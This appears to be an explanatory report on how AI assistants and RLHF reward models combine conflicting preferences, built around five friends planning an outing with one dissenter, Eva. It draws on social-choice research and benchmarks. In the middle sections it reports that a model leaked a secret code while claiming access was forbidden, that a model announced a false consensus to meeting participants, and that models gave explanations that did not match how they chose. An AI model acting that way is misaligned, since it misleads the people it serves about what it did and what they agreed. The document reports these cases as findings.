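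People's judgments are still useful evidence. If many careful people find a choice unfair, a developer should look for what they noticed that the rule leaves out. The scores alone can't show this, but the participants' reasons might. Waterschoot and colleagues plan to collect such reasons from people, so that the model no longer has to learn from invented ones.

Studies of real groups remain small. *GREAT* describes a tool that researchers tried with 72 people in 18 groups, where taking members' interactions into account increased group satisfaction. Long-term evidence is harder to get because group recommenders have not been widely adopted on real-world platforms (Karahodža, Delić and Ricci, 2025). To find out whether Eva accepts being overruled, researchers would have to follow groups through several real decisions and ask her privately after the trip whether she would let the assistant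 choose the same way again.

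## How language models combine conflicting preferences

An assistant planning for five people will produce a plan even if nobody tells it how to weigh their wishes. The plan depends partly on the assistant's training, which also involves combining the preferences of people who disagree.

Developers train most chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that these methods assume a single reward function for everyone, although raters often disagree.

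Suppose the five friends are the raters, and the three answers recommend the hike, the boat trip and the museum. Each friend compares all three pairs of answers.

| Comparison | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev choose | Eva chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hike or boat trip | Hike | Boat trip |
| Hike or museum | Hike | Museum |
| Boat trip or museum | Boat trip | Museum |

The hike wins 8 of the 15 comparisons, the boat trip 5 and the museum 2. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks the hike first, although the boat trip has the highest sum of ratings. The comparisons do not include Eva's rating of 0.

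### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The friends' wins are also their Borda points, and this is no coincidence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks options by their Borda count whenever it pools raters without knowing who made which choice. The method assumes that a rater picks *x* over *y* with probability

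P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*y*) − *s*(*x*)))

where *s*(*x*) is the score of *x*. Training looks for the scores that make the actual choices most likely. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the best scores predict the right total number of wins for each option. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so options with more wins get higher scores.

For the friends, the scores are about 0.97 for the hike, 0 for the boat trip and −0.97 for the museum. From these scores, the formula predicts that raters would choose the hike over the boat trip 73 per cent of the time and over the museum 87 per cent of the time. The true figure is 80 per cent for both, but the predicted total of 8 wins for the hike is correct.

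Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college. Like Eva, these students have far more at stake than the majority.

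More comparisons would not solve the problem. The boat trip has the highest total, 33 to 32, if Eva rates the hike 0, but the hike wins 36 to 33 if she rates it 4. Her choices are the same in both cases, so any method that learns only from choices must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general, even with unlimited data.

The Borda theorem also assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs of responses, and a model that can set each response's score independently. Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from a few comparisons per request, so their rankings may differ from an exact Borda count. A more basic problem is that the data don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, and training a different model can't supply that information.

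### When comparisons do show strength

*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to teach reward models how strong a preference is, but notes that ordinary training often captures some of this already. People choose more consistently when they feel more strongly, so how often they pick an option can show how much they prefer it.

Whether this helps Eva depends on how inconsistent her friends are. Suppose each friend chooses according to the formula above, with their own ratings as the scores. Ana would pick the hike over the boat trip 73 per cent of the time and Eva less than 1 per cent of the time, so the hike would win 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons. If their ratings were divided by five, the friends would be much less consistent. Ana would pick the hike only 55 per cent of the time and Eva 27 per cent, so the boat trip would win narrowly, with 51 per cent. But people who slightly prefer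 the hike may well choose it every time, and then their choices look the same as those of people who love it.

The result also depends on the range of options. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces a rater's rating of an option with the share of options that the rater likes less. Suppose the friends compared hundreds of outings, and each friend's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10. Ana prefers the hike to the boat trip by one point, so a tenth of the outings would fall between the two in her ranking. Eva prefers the boat trip by five points, so half would fall between them in hers. The Borda count would then agree with the sum of the ratings and put the boat trip first. But if Ana rated nearly every outing between 6 and 8, about half of them would fall within her one-point gap, and her mild preference would count about as much as Eva's strong one.

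Siththaranjan and colleagues expect that the Borda count will usually give extreme ratings less weight than adding up the ratings would. They don't think this is always bad, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Averaging a majority and a minority

Another way to combine people's preferences is to learn a scoring formula for each person and average the formulas. Each formula assigns weights to the features of an option, such as the effort, view and price of an outing. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) learned these formulas for the 1.3 million participants in the Moral Machine survey from about 18 million comparisons.

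Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what averaging does to a minority. Their model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 0° they agree on every pair of options, at 90° on half, and at 180° on none. They then looked only at the pairs on which the groups disagree, and asked how often the averaged formula picks the option the minority prefers.

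For a minority of one in five, such as Eva, their model gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Choices they disagree about | Disagreements the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% |

A proportional rule would give Eva 20 per cent. Averaging always gives her less, and her share shrinks as she and her friends disagree about more things, because their weights cancel out more of hers.

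These figures assume everyone is honest. If the groups can misreport their weights, the majority can offset whatever the minority reports and make the average match its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disagreement whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its report. For a minority of one in five, a stable outcome exists unless the angle is about 165° or more. They also argue informally that this doesn't require the members of a group to coordinate.

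Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie, but the majority would then win every disagreement, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their formula would give the minority its proportional share, but it would have the same drawbacks as drawing a name for the free day.

The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers didn't test it on a working assistant. It also omits strength of preference, because all the arrows have the same length. Eva's weights can show that she cares more about effort than about the view, but not that she cares more about the whole outing than Ana does.

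### Attempts to correct the training

The missing information matters more for some groups than for others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes research on distortion, which measures how much total satisfaction a system can lose by learning from comparisons alone. The five friends lose one point out of 33 by hiking instead of taking the boat. If Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev had rated the boat trip 7.9 instead of 7, they would have made the same choices, but the group would have lost 4.6 points.

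One kind of correction tries to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on artificial data in which people agreed about most options, while the rest were excellent for half the population and worthless for the other half. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count rather than the average benefit. The new method correctly gave the contested options a wide range. The developer can then inspect these options by hand or penalise them for their uncertainty. The penalty would tend to favour safe compromises, but a wide range doesn't show which raters would suffer or whether they have a good reason to object.

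*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) proposes keeping conflicting groups of raters separate while the reward model learns. This makes sense for a chatbot that can give each person a different answer. But the five friends need a shared outing, so separating Eva's preferences from the others' only postpones the problem of combining them. The paper's experiment uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, split equally among those who prefer short, detailed and technical answers, so it doesn't test how a small minority fares.

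A developer could instead give some raters' data more weight. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard training guarantees only that the effects of small changes to the data sources' weights on total welfare average to zero across the sources. With the best possible weights, a small change to any one source's weight would have no effect on total welfare. If it does have an effect, changing the weights may increase total welfare.

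But changing the weight of Eva's choices can't make the boat trip the sole winner, even though it has the highest sum of ratings. If each of her choices counts *w* times, the hike has 8 wins, the boat trip 4 + *w* and the museum 2*w*. The hike comes first when *w* is below 4 and the museum when it is above 4. The boat trip is always halfway between them, so it can at best tie for first. For it to win, the training data would have to show how much each friend prefers one outing to another.

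*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. This is the most direct of the corrections, since it measures strength of preference, which comparisons leave out. A reward model trained to predict the amounts can treat a $5 difference as five times a $1 difference, whereas a rating scale from 1 to 5 doesn't justify that kind of calculation. The paper argues that, with enough data, this method always yields the most preferred model. However, wealthier raters would have more influence, and raters who don't have to pay can exaggerate.

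### Carrying out a stated rule

Reward models affect which answers a finished assistant tends to give, but they don't determine how it combines five people's ratings in a chat. When Ana asks where the group should go, the assistant won't necessarily count Borda points. Researchers have to test its behavior in such cases separately.

In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested whether models can apply a rule that the user describes. They invented 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members and assigned each member random ratings for 5 to 50 options. They then gave four small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each group's ratings and a description of one of four rules, and asked for the winning option. If options tied, any of them counted as correct.

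The best model, Phi-4, was right 83 per cent of the time, Mistral 73 per cent, and Llama and Gemma 56 per cent each. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, but all four models did worse from 100 ratings onwards. The friends' table has only 15 ratings, so Phi-4 would probably get it right. If the friends were choosing among forty restaurants, the table would have 200 ratings, which is in the range where all four models did worse.

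The models also applied some rules more accurately than others. They were right 82 per cent of the time for "most pleasure", which picks the option with the highest rating from any single member, 69 per cent for approval voting and 62 per cent for the additive rule. They did worst on the least-misery rule, at 58 per cent, even though it often produces ties, so that several answers are acceptable. A group that asks a model to use this rule to protect someone like Eva may therefore get a choice that doesn't follow it.

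With 400 ratings, Phi-4 found the right option 40 per cent of the time when the prompt grouped the ratings by option, but only 16 per cent when it grouped them by member. People in a chat usually write the second way, putting all their likes and dislikes in one message. Adding three worked examples to the prompt helped most, raising Phi-4's accuracy from 57 to 85 per cent in groups with 50 options. Asking the model to explain its answer barely helped.

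Larger and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but no assistant has to add up ratings without tools. It can turn the messages into a table, ask the friends to check it, and use code to apply the rule.

### Choosing without a stated rule

In most chats, nobody tells the model what rule to use for combining preferences. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, therefore asked four small models for group recommendations without specifying a rule. They gave the models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four people, who had rated 25, 50 or 75 options from 0 to 100. The models listed ten options for each group and explained how they had chosen them.

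The researchers compared the models' lists with those that four standard rules would produce. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the models' average scores with 25 options, where a random list scored about 0.67.

| Model | Additive rule | Most pleasure | Approval voting | Least-misery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
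| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The models' choices mostly resembled those of the additive rule, although Gemma's were closer to "most pleasure". All four models' choices least resembled those of the least-misery rule, even with 50 and 75 options. So a model whose training resembles a vote may still do something like adding when given numbers. That is fairly good news for Eva, since the additive rule leads to the boat. Gemma's tendency is worse for her, because "most pleasure" leads to the hike, which has the highest single rating in the friends' table, an 8.

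However, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because when ratings are random, options with a high sum often also have a high lowest rating, so different rules produce similar lists. The friends' case is difficult because the rules produce different winners. The researchers found little difference between groups with similar tastes and groups with different tastes, but they didn't separately study groups with one dissenter.

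The explanations were less consistent than the choices. At least 94 per cent of Phi-4's explanations described averaging the ratings, whatever the number of options, which fits its results fairly well. Gemma's explanations also usually described averaging, even with 25 and 50 options, where its choices were closer to "most pleasure". With 25 options, 76 per cent of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it, for example by calling the choices "well-liked by the group". With 75 options, 64 per cent of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, but the options had labels like "Item_12" and no descriptions, so the model had no information about whether they were different kinds of things.

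These comparisons show that a plausible explanation isn't good evidence of how a model made its choice, though they don't prove that any particular explanation was false. If the assistant tells Eva that it averaged the ratings, she can add them up to check, but only if she can see them. She can't learn how it counted her 0 from being told that the hike is popular.

### Several users with different authority

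Wishes in a chat rarely arrive as a table of numbers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from several simulated users at once. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, is set in workplaces. It describes the assistant's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*)

among the actions that the rules allow. *U*ᵢ is how good the action is for user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that user's priority. With equal priorities and no restrictions, this is the additive rule. The rules can also exclude actions altogether, such as revealing a secret to someone without permission, however much the other users would benefit.

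The benchmark has three scenarios:

- Following instructions: users with different levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. If a chief executive wants to stop a project and an engineer wants to continue it, the assistant should follow the chief executive. It has to select the right requests and then carry them out.
- Controlling access: the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission or put pressure on it.
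- Scheduling a meeting: the assistant has to find a time when all the required participants are available. In half of the cases they state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it.

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
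| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

All scores are out of 100. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average and scheduling scores, but it failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases.

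Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent when users' requests were compatible to 86.8 per cent when they conflicted, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent. Part of the drop may be because the requests in the conflict cases were harder. When Yang and colleagues gave four older models only the highest-ranking users' requests, two improved, one stayed about the same and one did worse. All four should have improved if conflict were the only problem.

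Privacy protection tended to weaken as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret but often failed to give authorised users what they were entitled to. In the friends' group, such an assistant could keep Eva's heart condition secret but also fail to mention the step-free route she asked it to request. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused an unauthorised user, then revealed a confidential code while still saying that direct access was prohibited. A group assistant could similarly refuse to discuss Eva's health, then reveal her condition by recommending something "easier on the heart".

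Scheduling was the hardest task, and keeping track of several people seems to be the main reason. Yang and colleagues repeated the task with four older models and a single organiser who answered for everyone, using everyone's calendars. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, although the participants and their constraints were the same. Larger groups also succeeded less often and needed more turns. The exact figures depend on how well the participants are simulated, as success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

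None of the scenarios tests how an assistant should weigh conflicting wishes. Yang and colleagues fixed everyone's priorities in advance, and they emphasise that the benchmark therefore measures compliance with explicit rules. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. The benchmark ranks a chief executive above an engineer, for example, but Eva's holiday group has no such ranking. A model with perfect scores might still send her on the hike, or let her overrule the others every day.

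### Which mistakes would hurt Eva most

No study covered here measured how models' mistakes affect a lone dissenter, so what follows is inference. In the friends' case, if a model leaves out one friend's ratings, the mistake matters only if that friend is Eva, the lone dissenter.

| Whose ratings the assistant loses | Additive rule | Least-misery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Boat trip | Museum |
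| Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's or Dev's | Boat trip | Museum |
| Eva's | Hike | Hike |

If the assistant leaves out Ana's preferences, they are still represented because her friends want the same things, but nobody else shares Eva's. So even if a model leaves out each member equally often, its mistakes favour the majority, and both protective rules turn into majority rule. Models are less reliable in long chats and large groups, so these carry the greatest risk for people with unusual preferences.

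A false claim of agreement is probably even worse. In one of the scheduling tests, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert, a required participant, replied that he had system maintenance then and could come only at 11:00 or 14:00. Another participant, Oliver, suggested 11:00 or 13:00. The model never asked the others about 11:00, which suited both Rupert and Oliver. Instead, it announced a consensus on 10:30, thanked Oliver for being flexible and told Rupert that it had found a time that worked for him.

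Llama 3 70B is an old model with one of the lowest scheduling scores, so this example doesn't show how often current assistants make the same mistake. But it would be especially hard for Eva to correct. Her four friends would have no reason to question an announcement that gives them what they want, and she would have to reopen a decision that everyone else thinks she accepted. If she said nothing, the assistant might also record the hike as something she likes.

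Lubos and colleagues warn that members may hide what they want to keep the peace, and that a recommender that has only their stated preferences may wrongly treat this as consensus. They suggest looking for patterns, such as a member who always copies another's ratings. If Eva changes her 0 to an 8 right after Ana posts her rating, the assistant should ask Eva privately about the change before counting it.

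Developers could test for these failures with the friends' table. They could give Eva's ratings to each friend in turn, change the order of the messages, and vary how much the dissenter writes. The assistant should choose the same outing each time. Developers could then change only Eva's rating of the hike, from 0 to 4, to see whether the assistant takes any account of how much she dislikes it.

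## Who should decide how the trade-off is made

An assistant that passed these tests would take account of Eva's ratings wherever they appeared in the chat. But it would still combine them with her friends' ratings using a rule that nobody in the group chose. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) calls the right to choose this rule aggregation-rule authority, and distinguishes it from the ability to carry out a rule. For example, being able to work out a tax bill at any rate doesn't entitle an accountant to set the rate.

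Who chooses the rule matters only when the choice changes the result. If Eva loved hiking as much as the others, any sensible rule would result in a hike. With her actual ratings, the three main rules result in three different outings, so whoever chooses the rule in effect chooses the outing.

### The friends, the organiser, the company or the model

The friends themselves are the obvious people to decide. They will spend the day doing whatever the assistant books, and they know who exaggerates and who never complains. Eva would also have little reason to complain about a rule she had accepted. But friends who disagree about the outing will probably disagree about the rule too, and then four of them can impose a rule that suits those four.

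In practice, one person often decides. Ana may have found the hotel, compared the prices and typed the request. Groups depend on people like her because a plan that nobody organises tends not to happen. At work, the organiser may also have authority over the others, as in Muses-Bench, where a chief executive outranks an engineer. Someone who pays has a claim as well. If Chloe's parents were treating the five to a day out, they could reasonably refuse to spend more than €200. But a say over money doesn't entitle them to decide how many mild preferences outweigh a strong one, any more than buying dinner entitles someone to order for the whole table. Ana's claim is weaker still if it rests on having typed first. An assistant that treats her as its user, and the others as details of her request, gives her the authority to decide without anyone noticing.

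The company that develops the assistant could set a default in advance. It doesn't know whether the default will favour Ana or Eva on a given day, so it can be more impartial than either of them. It can also publish the default and test whether its model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives predictability as a reason for having defaults in general, since people can anticipate what an assistant will do without writing instructions each time.

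However, a company serves millions of groups and knows little about any of them, so a rule that works for colleagues choosing lunch may be wrong for a family with a frail grandfather. Companies also have interests of their own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. In an article that appears in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany praises its openness but reads it as generally putting Anthropic's interests above those of users. He is writing about conflicts between the company and its customers, not between Ana and Eva. Still, a company that counts satisfied subscribers could see a booking that delights four of them and upsets one as a success.

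The model has no stake in the hike, can read all five friends' messages, and could suit the rule to the group, as the system that Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile trained on people's fairness judgments does. But intelligence doesn't show which ethical trade-off to make. OpenAI makes this argument about its own models, contrasting ethics with mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and intelligence can often replace detailed rules. Leaving the choice to the model also makes the result depend on which model the group happens to use.

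Finally, Eva should decide the personal matters, which are whether she goes and what happens to her museum visit. Her authority here is the easiest to defend because nobody has to compare her feelings with Ana's. It is also narrow, and doesn't extend to the group's destination. Eva could argue that the destination is a personal matter too because this is her holiday, but the same is true for each of the other four, and five people can't each decide it alone.

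### A vote on the rule needs a rule

If the friends should decide together, they could vote on the rule, but they can see where each rule leads, so they will probably rate the rules just as they rate the outings. In a majority vote, majority rule wins four to one, because it leads to the hike. If the friends add up their ratings of the rules, the additive rule wins with 33 points. If they choose the rule whose lowest rating is highest, the least-misery rule wins, with a lowest rating of 6.

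Whichever of the three rules the friends use to choose a rule, they will choose that same one, so voting on the rule amounts to voting on the outing. Further votes on how to choose the rule would turn out the same way. In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a voting rule self-stable if a group voting under it would decide to keep it. All three rules meet that standard, so it can't help the friends choose among them.

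The regress is less severe if the friends care about more than today's outing. Ana might vote for the least-misery rule because she gets seasick and can imagine being the odd one out tomorrow.

### Agreeing on the rules before the holiday

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock based their argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) on that kind of uncertainty. They distinguished choosing rules, which they called constitutional choice, from the choices people later make under those rules. Before the holiday, none of the friends knows which disputes will come up, so each has a reason to want a rule they could tolerate whether they win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock therefore thought people could agree unanimously on rules even if they would never agree on an outing. Requiring unanimity at this stage also ends the regress in a principled way, because anyone who expects a rule to treat them badly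 can refuse it.

The rule that everyone adopts doesn't itself have to require unanimity. Suppose a plan needs the consent of *k* of the five friends. Plans that go ahead against a member's wishes cost that member *E*(*k*) on average, which falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when all five must consent. Winning people's consent costs time and argument, *D*(*k*), which rises with *k*. The best *k* is the one that minimises

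*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

Different decisions can need different rules, and majority rule has no special status in this account. A bad lunch does little harm, so it may be enough for two or three people to agree. It may be worth the effort of persuading everyone before booking a non-refundable climb, because a bad choice there can do a lot of harm.

People who don't know whose position they will be in can still disagree about which rule to use. Suppose the friends expect many days like this one, and each thinks they are equally likely to be any of the five people in the table. On average, the hike is then worth 6.4 points, the boat trip 6.6 and the museum 6. Someone who cares only about the average would accept the additive rule. A more cautious person might prefer a certain 6 from the museum to an average of 6.6 from the boat trip, and would insist on the least-misery rule.

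Eva isn't really uncertain either. She knows about her knee, if that is her reason, and after ten dinners at the same steakhouse she can guess who will be in the minority next time. If she refuses majority rule and the others refuse anything else, the existing arrangements stay in place. That suits her here, because her itinerary originally included a museum visit. If the group had already paid for the hike, the same deadlock would suit the other four. Requiring unanimity, which nobody voted for either, therefore favours whoever prefers the existing arrangements.

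### Letting the preferences select the rule

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, try to choose a rule without asking people which one they want. They judge a rule by its consistency, meaning whether it would give much the same answer if a similar set of people took part. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference checked its reviewing this way in 2014 and 2021. Separate panels assessed the same papers and disagreed on more than half of those accepted, which made the decisions look arbitrary.

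A group usually votes only once, so Berker and colleagues create the second vote by dividing the voters:

1. Someone lists the acceptable rules, for example those that treat all members alike and all options alike.
2. A program splits the members at random into two halves.
3. It applies each rule to both halves and compares the two rankings. Every pair of options that the halves put in opposite order adds 1 to the rule's disagreement score, and every pair that either half leaves tied adds ½.
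4. It repeats this for many random splits and selects the rule with the lowest average score.

In the worked example, a third of the voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, a third rank them *a*, *c*, *b*, and a third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The method compares plurality, which counts first places, with veto, which counts last places. Each option is last for a third of the voters, so any order that veto produces within a half is due to chance, and its average disagreement is at least 1.5. The options differ clearly in first places, which keeps plurality's average disagreement to about 1.3 at most, so the method selects plurality.

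Berker and colleagues note that the method also works with ratings, so we can try it on the friends. With only five people, we can go through every split instead of sampling. Suppose Eva is in a half with two of the others. Every rule ranks the hike first, the boat second and the museum last for the other two friends. In Eva's half, majority rule gives the same order. The additive rule gives the boat 19 points, the museum 18 and the hike 16, which switches the order of two of the three pairs of activities. The least-misery rule reverses the whole order. The scores averaged over all the splits are as follows.

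| Candidate rule | Average disagreement (the most possible is 3) |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.66 |
| Additive rule | 2.03 |
| Least-misery rule | 2.91 |

So the method selects majority rule, and the friends go hiking. Eva can be in only one half at a time, so the halves disagree more when a rule gives her wishes more weight. In a crowd of five hundred with the same mix of tastes, each half would contain about fifty people like Eva, and the least-misery rule would choose the museum in both. The method therefore suits conferences and elections better than small groups, because in a small group it treats a lone dissenter's wishes as noise.

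It has the advantage that Ana couldn't look at the ratings and then argue for whichever rule leads to the hike. Berker and colleagues likewise hope to stop powerful people from changing the rules in their own favour. But someone still has to list the acceptable rules and decide that consistency is what matters, so the question of who decides now applies to those choices.

At that level, too, nobody can have everything. Berker and colleagues consider three reasonable demands on a method for picking rules:

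- If everyone turns their ranking upside down, the method should turn its rule upside down as well, replacing plurality with veto, for example.
- If only people's first places carry information, and the rest of each ranking is evenly shuffled, the method should select plurality.
- If the method selects the same rule for two separate groups, it should select that rule for the groups combined.

They prove that no method that treats voters alike can meet all three demands. Their own method fails the one about combined groups. A voter who ranks an option higher can also lower its final place, because the change may lead the method to select a different rule.

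### Du's audit of three models

In most chats, nobody mentions how to weigh the majority's preferences against one person's strong wishes. Du, an independent researcher, tested what language models do in that case, and whether they behave differently if the user says who should decide.

The audit used 2,000 preference profiles, each with two people's ratings of five options. Half used random ratings from 0 to 10. The other half used ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, for pairs of people who had rated the same five films. The additive and least-misery rules chose different options in 1,200 profiles. In another 400, both people had the same favourite, and in the last 400, their favourites differed but the two rules agreed.

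Du gave every profile to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses. In one condition, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In another, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user first if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the third, the user delegated that decision, asking the model to pick a reasonable approach and explain it briefly. Du measured how often the models committed, meaning that they endorsed one option before the user said anything more.

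| Condition and type of profile | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority unspecified, rules disagree | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| User keeps authority, rules disagree | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| User delegates authority, rules disagree | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User keeps authority, both people share a favourite | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| User keeps authority, favourites differ but rules agree | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

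The top row describes ordinary use best. Unless the user raised the question of authority, the models nearly always went straight to a recommendation. When the user kept the authority to decide, the models almost never did this (0.08 per cent is one response out of 1,200). In at least 99.9 per cent of these cases, each model explained which approach led to which option and asked the user how to combine the preferences. The prompt had told them to consult the user, so this shows that they can follow such an instruction, but not that they would hold back from recommending without one.

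When both people had the same favourite, the models usually recommended it, even if the user had kept the authority to decide. The models differed much more when the favourites differed but both rules pointed to the same option. Claude committed to that option in about two-thirds of these cases, and GPT in only one in a hundred. GPT's caution is partly justified because a third rule might have pointed to a different option, but it would mean asking a group many questions about a decision as minor as lunch.

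Delegating the choice to the models didn't determine what they chose. The next table shows how often their choices matched the additive rule when that rule and the least-misery rule led to different options. Nearly all the other choices matched the least-misery rule.

| Ratings and condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, authority unspecified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
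| Random ratings, authority delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, authority unspecified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, authority delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

In one of Du's cases, the user rates option C at 1 and the other person rates it at 9, while both rate option D at 4. C has the higher total, but D has the higher minimum. When given the authority to decide, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D, so the user would get an option they rated 1 or 4 depending on which company's product they had opened.

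When Du named the rule, all three models found the right option in every one of 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they differed. Their own choices were unstable, and the same group could get a different plan by asking again. When Du repeated an identical prompt that left the authority unspecified, the chosen option changed in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. Presenting the same numbers as a choice between restaurants or trips also changed 14 to 24 per cent of answers. It would therefore be wrong to call Claude a least-misery model or GPT an additive one.

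These results come from a preprint by a single author. An automated judge classified the responses, though a person who checked 270 of them without knowing the judge's answers agreed with it at least 98.5 per cent of the time. The tasks were also very simple. The models gave one reply about a table of ratings, whereas real friends argue, change their minds and don't rate their options numerically. Recommending an outing is also less serious than booking one, because the friends can still say no.

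Having only two people in each group is a bigger limitation. Two people who disagree have no majority, so the audit can't show whether a model would side with four friends against one. It also obscures a problem with handing the choice back to the user, who is one of the two people whose wishes conflict. Whoever rated C at 1 has an obvious reason to say that the least-misery rule is fairer. If an assistant asks only Ana how to weigh Eva's wishes, it lets Ana decide how the trade-off is made.

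### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

Both companies have published documents about whose instructions their models should follow. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives instructions five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, these are OpenAI's fixed rules, its system messages, the instructions of developers who build on its models, users' requests, and guidelines that the context can override. A travel company could therefore write the least-misery rule into its developer instructions, and the friends couldn't remove it just by asking.

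But Ana and Eva are both users, so the levels don't rank one above the other. Within a level, a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. This makes sense for one person who changes her mind. Applied literally to a group chat, it would mean that the group goes to the museum if Eva writes last and up the mountain if Ana does. OpenAI also tells the model to consider the intention behind an instruction and to resolve conflicts by the overall purpose, which should prevent that. But the purpose of "plan our free day" doesn't determine how much Eva's 0 should count.

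Eva is worse off if Ana uses the assistant alone and pastes in her friends' messages. The Model Spec treats quoted text as information with no authority of its own. This protects users from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, but it also means that Eva's "please keep my museum visit" is only a fact to consider, while Ana's "book the hike for five" is an instruction. The assistant should also generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid unnecessary questions. That saves time with most people but works against Eva, the one friend whose wishes differ from the average.

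The Model Spec's provisions about taking action help Eva more. Before starting a task, the assistant and the user should agree on its scope, including what the assistant may spend, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The assistant should prefer reversible steps and disturb other people as little as possible, even if they aren't its users. By that standard, it shouldn't have cancelled Eva's museum visit without asking her. But the Model Spec's example is a business trip to London for one traveller, who confirms the dates, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000. If Ana alone confirmed a plan for five people, the assistant could keep to the agreed scope without consulting the other four.

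OpenAI later published revised editions in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the model can do, and none is about disagreements between users.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of "principal" that Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Ana and Eva are both end users, so this division can't settle their dispute either.

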